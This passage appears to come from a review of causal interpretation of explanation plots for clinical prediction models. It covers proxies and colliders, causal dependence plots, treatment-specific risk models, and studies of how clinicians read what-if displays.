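Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study a narrower question: when does a change in the prediction show that an input is a direct cause of the outcome at all? Their warning example is a model that predicts more drownings when someone enters higher ice-cream sales. They prove that, on average over a data set, changing an input changes the prediction if and only if the input is a direct cause, provided that:

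- the data include every relevant variable
- no input is an effect of the outcome
- the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly
- the statistical relations in the data match the causal structure, so that no effects happen to cancel out.

Few clinical data sets come close to including every direct cause of the outcome. Cheng and colleagues show that when a direct cause is missing, an input it affects, which they call a proxy, can take its place in the model. Blood pressure, for example, can be a proxy for shock. The prediction changes with the proxy, even though changing the proxy in a patient would not change the missing cause.

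Zhao and Hastie think the plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. They also point out that checking the back-door criterion takes considerable knowledge of the subject, and that people who collect data for prediction usually neglect this knowledge.

### A trial with random treatment

The depression trial that Goldstein and colleagues used is about as favourable a case as medicine offers for reading the curve as the effect of changing the input. They vary the treatment, which is either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, and they write that switching it in the model corresponds to the counterfactual of how the same patient might have responded to the other treatment.

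The trial meets both back-door conditions. Treatments were assigned at random, so no common cause links the treatment to the outcome. The 37 other inputs describe the patients' backgrounds and medical histories, which the treatment could not have affected. Patients of many kinds also received each treatment. The flat average curve can therefore be read causally, as showing that neither treatment was better overall. This agrees with the trial's original analysis, which found no significant difference.

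The individual curves are less certain. Their predicted differences between the two treatments range from 3 points better to 3 points worse on the depression scale, but each of the 156 patients received only one treatment, so nobody can compare a patient's predicted difference with the real one. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that the model correctly predicts which patients benefit from which treatment.

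A rough calculation shows how hard that is. If half the patients were married, the treatments were evenly split, and the scores had a standard deviation of 7 points, the treatment difference among married patients would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. An apparent advantage of 2 points could easily be chance, and 3 points would be borderline. The model explained about 40% of the variation in the scores it was fitted to, and it makes a separate prediction for every combination of 37 inputs, not just for two groups.

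Goldstein and colleagues' line-up test is some evidence that the treatments work differently for different people, but not that any one person's curve is right. The trial also didn't randomise marital status, so married patients may respond better to therapy because of something associated with marriage, such as age or income. A doctor could still use marital status to choose a treatment if the pattern held up in new patients, but getting married might not improve a patient's response to therapy.

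### Profiles called "counterfactual"

Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for models without any such design. In *Revealing the impact of psychiatric comorbidities on treatment outcome in early psychosis*, van Dee, Kia and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 66 patients to predict whether their symptoms would go into remission. For each patient, they reversed 48 yes-or-no entries about other psychiatric problems, one at a time. Entering a current depressive episode lowered the predicted chance of remission, while entering current suicidality or past-year substance abuse raised it, typically by around 5 percentage points.

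This result doesn't show that suicidality helps patients recover. It could be due to chance, because the numbers are small: 20% of the patients had been suicidal in the past month, and only about three of the 66 had any substance use disorder. The way patients entered the analysis could also produce it. The trial enrolled 446 people, and those who went into remission during the first four weeks of treatment did not continue to the second phase, from which the 66 come. Some patients may fail to improve early because they are suicidal, and others because their illness resists the drugs. If so, the suicidal patients who remain are less likely than the others to have a resistant illness, so more of them recover later. Early failure to improve is a "collider" here, a common effect of two causes, and selecting patients by it creates a link between those causes. Adding inputs to a model isn't always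 safer, because an input that is a collider can create the same kind of link.

Siddiqui, Al-Musa and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Survival Modeling in Pediatric Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation*, use the word for actual ceteris-paribus profiles. They studied 839 children who received stem cell transplants at a hospital in Riyadh between 2010 and 2016. One set of models predicts survival from day 100 onwards, using the 721 children who were still alive and under observation then. Patient 11 had survived more than ten years. The profiles show this patient's predicted survival over time for different values of each of six inputs:

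| Input | Patient 11's value | Could anyone change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | inherited haemoglobin disorder | no |
| Age at transplant | 6.1 years | only before the transplant, through its timing |
| Source of stem cells | bone marrow | only before the transplant, if there was another source |
| Donor's tissue type | identical | only before the transplant, if there was another donor |
| Blocked liver veins by day 100 | yes | only by preventing the complication |
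| Acute graft-versus-host disease by day 100 (donor cells attack the patient's body) | no | only before day 100 |

On day 100, when the model makes its prediction, all six are in the past. According to the text, changing the diagnosis shifted Patient 11's predicted survival the most, but the diagnosis is the only entry that nobody could ever have altered.

In the results, Siddiqui and colleagues describe the profiles as "counterfactual, patient-specific explanations" and refer to "clinically plausible modifications" of the inputs. In the legend under the same figure, they call the profiles a sensitivity analysis of the fitted model and warn against reading them as the causal effect of changing any variable. The legend is right, but someone who reads only the main text could easily think the profiles show causal effects.

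The source of the stem cells is the most tempting input to read causally, because doctors choose it. Among allogeneic transplants, which use cells from a donor, the death rate after cord blood was 3.2 times the rate after bone marrow. Adjusting for age, diagnosis, tissue match and the liver complication reduced the ratio to 1.7 (95% interval 0.9 to 2.9), so much of the raw difference is associated with those factors. But the liver complication occurs after the cells are chosen, so adjusting for it may also have removed part of a real effect.

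The day-100 profile has further problems as a guide to that choice. It holds both complications fixed, although a different graft might have changed whether they occurred. It also leaves out the children who died before day 100, who account for nearly half of the 236 deaths. Siddiqui and colleagues fitted separate models to information available on the day of the transplant. A profile from one of those models would concern a decision that was still open, but the reasons why a child received cord blood could still confound it.

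### Causal dependence plots

If the trouble is that a profile holds everything else fixed, one remedy is to let the other inputs respond. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, do this with a second model, which describes how the inputs affect each other. For the woman who weighs 90 kg, the procedure would be:

1. Write down how weight affects pressure, for example pressure = 70 + 0.8 × weight + a personal deviation.
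2. Work out her deviation. The equation gives 142 at 90 kg and her actual pressure is 150, so it is 8.
3. Set her weight to 80 kg and recalculate her pressure with the same deviation: 70 + 64 + 8 = 142.
4. Run the prediction model on the record with both new values.
5. Repeat for the other weights and plot the predictions.

The resulting curve, called a total dependence plot, shows a predicted risk of 6.7% at 80 kg, while the ordinary profile shows 8.3%. Loftus and colleagues prove that the ordinary profile shows what they call the natural direct effect on the prediction, which is the part of the effect that doesn't go through other inputs.

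Their own example shows how far the two curves can diverge. Parents' income P raises school funding F, with F = 2P³, and graduates' salaries equal F − P² plus random noise. If income rises from 0.5 to 1, the direct effect lowers salaries by 0.75, but the increase in funding raises them by 1.75, for a total gain of 1. A curve that holds funding fixed would suggest that higher parental income lowers salaries.

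A random forest fitted to these data gave predictions that rose with income at fixed funding, although the true direct effect of income was negative. So knowing exactly how the inputs affect each other doesn't correct a prediction model that is wrong about how they affect the outcome. In the shock example, a causal dependence plot for blood pressure would be as misleading as the ordinary profile, because the missing variable is a common cause of blood pressure and death.

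The method also needs causal knowledge that may not exist. Loftus and colleagues applied it to a breast-mass data set with the same nine features that Lu and colleagues used, and used an algorithm to infer the causal links among some of them. The algorithm could not determine whether cell size affects cell shape or the reverse, so they examined the alternatives. They suggest plotting the range of curves from all plausible causal models. This is more honest than choosing one model, but the range covers only the models that someone has considered.

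### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A more direct approach is to build a model for the treatment decision from the start. The developers state which treatments to compare and when the choice takes place. They use only information available at that time, and the model predicts one risk for each treatment.

The data then have to support a causal comparison. Data from a randomised trial do, because treatment is assigned at random. Without randomisation, the developers need to hold fixed a set of variables that accounts for the common causes of treatment and outcome. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* calls this an adjustment set. For a drug that raises blood pressure, the common causes would include whatever made doctors think the patient needed it.

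A simpler option is to combine an ordinary risk model with a trial result. Suppose a trial found that a drug multiplies the odds of death by 0.8. Patient A's predicted risk of 5.2% corresponds to odds of 0.055, which the drug would lower to 0.044, a risk of 4.2%. This assumes that the drug has the same relative effect on everyone and that 5.2% is her risk without it. The second assumption fails if many of the patients used to develop the model were already taking the drug.

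*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) tests displays that resemble such a model. Clinicians choose a plan for fluids, diuretics (drugs that make the body shed fluid) and vasopressors, and see the patient's risk under that plan. One version shows the risk of dying in hospital. The display also highlights statistically significant differences between the chosen plan and the others, and a clinician could infer a recommendation from these.

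This is much closer to the doctor's question than a blood-pressure profile is. But the risk among similar patients who received vasopressors can differ from the risk this patient would have if given them, because doctors give vasopressors to the sickest patients. Unless the calculation adjusts for that, the drug will look dangerous for the same reason that asthma looked protective. A statistically significant difference does not rule this out, because a large data set makes confounded differences significant too.

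### What doctors and patients make of what-if displays

Warnings about causal reading matter only if people are inclined to read the displays that way, and some evidently are. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist in Germany, and showed them a prototype that predicts from seven blood values whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. One of the prototype's three explanations was a table of hypothetical scenarios with altered blood values and the resulting risks. The interviewers briefly explained each display before asking about it.

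Twelve of the 15 said the table helped them understand the prediction, but six had first misread its three rows as measurements over time. Seven found it too dense or slow to read. A ceteris-paribus profile might cause the same confusion, particularly one with age on the horizontal axis, because a line running from left to right looks like a forecast of the patient's future.

Participants disagreed most about treatment. Six thought the scenarios could help them work out treatment steps, and one cardiologist said that they show "which therapeutic paths we should pursue". But the table showed a lower risk at a higher level of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, and another cardiologist feared that this might prompt someone to wrongly give a transfusion. The internist pointed out that doctors can't directly influence NT-proBNP, a substance that a strained heart releases. NT-proBNP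 is a proxy in Cheng and colleagues' sense, because lowering the number in the record does nothing for the heart.

Most participants also said that the table increased their trust in the predictions. But Haas and colleagues had trained the model on only 173 observations and consider it inadequate for clinical use. Increased trust is a doubtful benefit if it comes from the display regardless of how good the model is.

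*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger evaluation of a dashboard that supports what-if exploration. Eleven health professionals first discussed a click-through prototype, then 45 professionals and 51 patients with diabetes assessed a working version online. They preferred displays that compared a patient's values with those of the whole patient population, and found them more informative than lists of important inputs or examples. When they recommended ways to lower a patient's risk, they often combined several displays.

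The designers noticed that automatic what-if methods can produce suggestions such as becoming 30 years younger. They therefore separated inputs that patients can control, such as body mass index, waist and physical activity, from those they can't, such as age and sex. This removes the absurd suggestions, but because of confounding, the model's slope for waist may still be a poor estimate of how much changing her waist size would alter a patient's risk.

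The two studies found different reactions to SHAP. Twelve of Haas and colleagues' participants ranked it first, ahead of the scenario table, while four Slovenian health workers whom Bhattacharya and colleagues consulted at the design stage found a SHAP-based dashboard too complex. The studies drew and introduced SHAP differently, so neither result is much evidence about the method itself.

Both studies measured what people thought of the displays, such as how useful or trustworthy they seemed, not whether the displays improved their decisions. People's opinions of a display can differ from its effect on their decisions. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw heatmaps, images that highlight the areas behind a prediction, made more accurate diagnoses than those who didn't, but overruled the model less often when it was wrong.

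None of these studies tests whether doctors who see a single-patient profile make better decisions than doctors who see only the predicted risk. A useful test would include patients, such as those with asthma, for whom the curve and the medical evidence suggest different actions.
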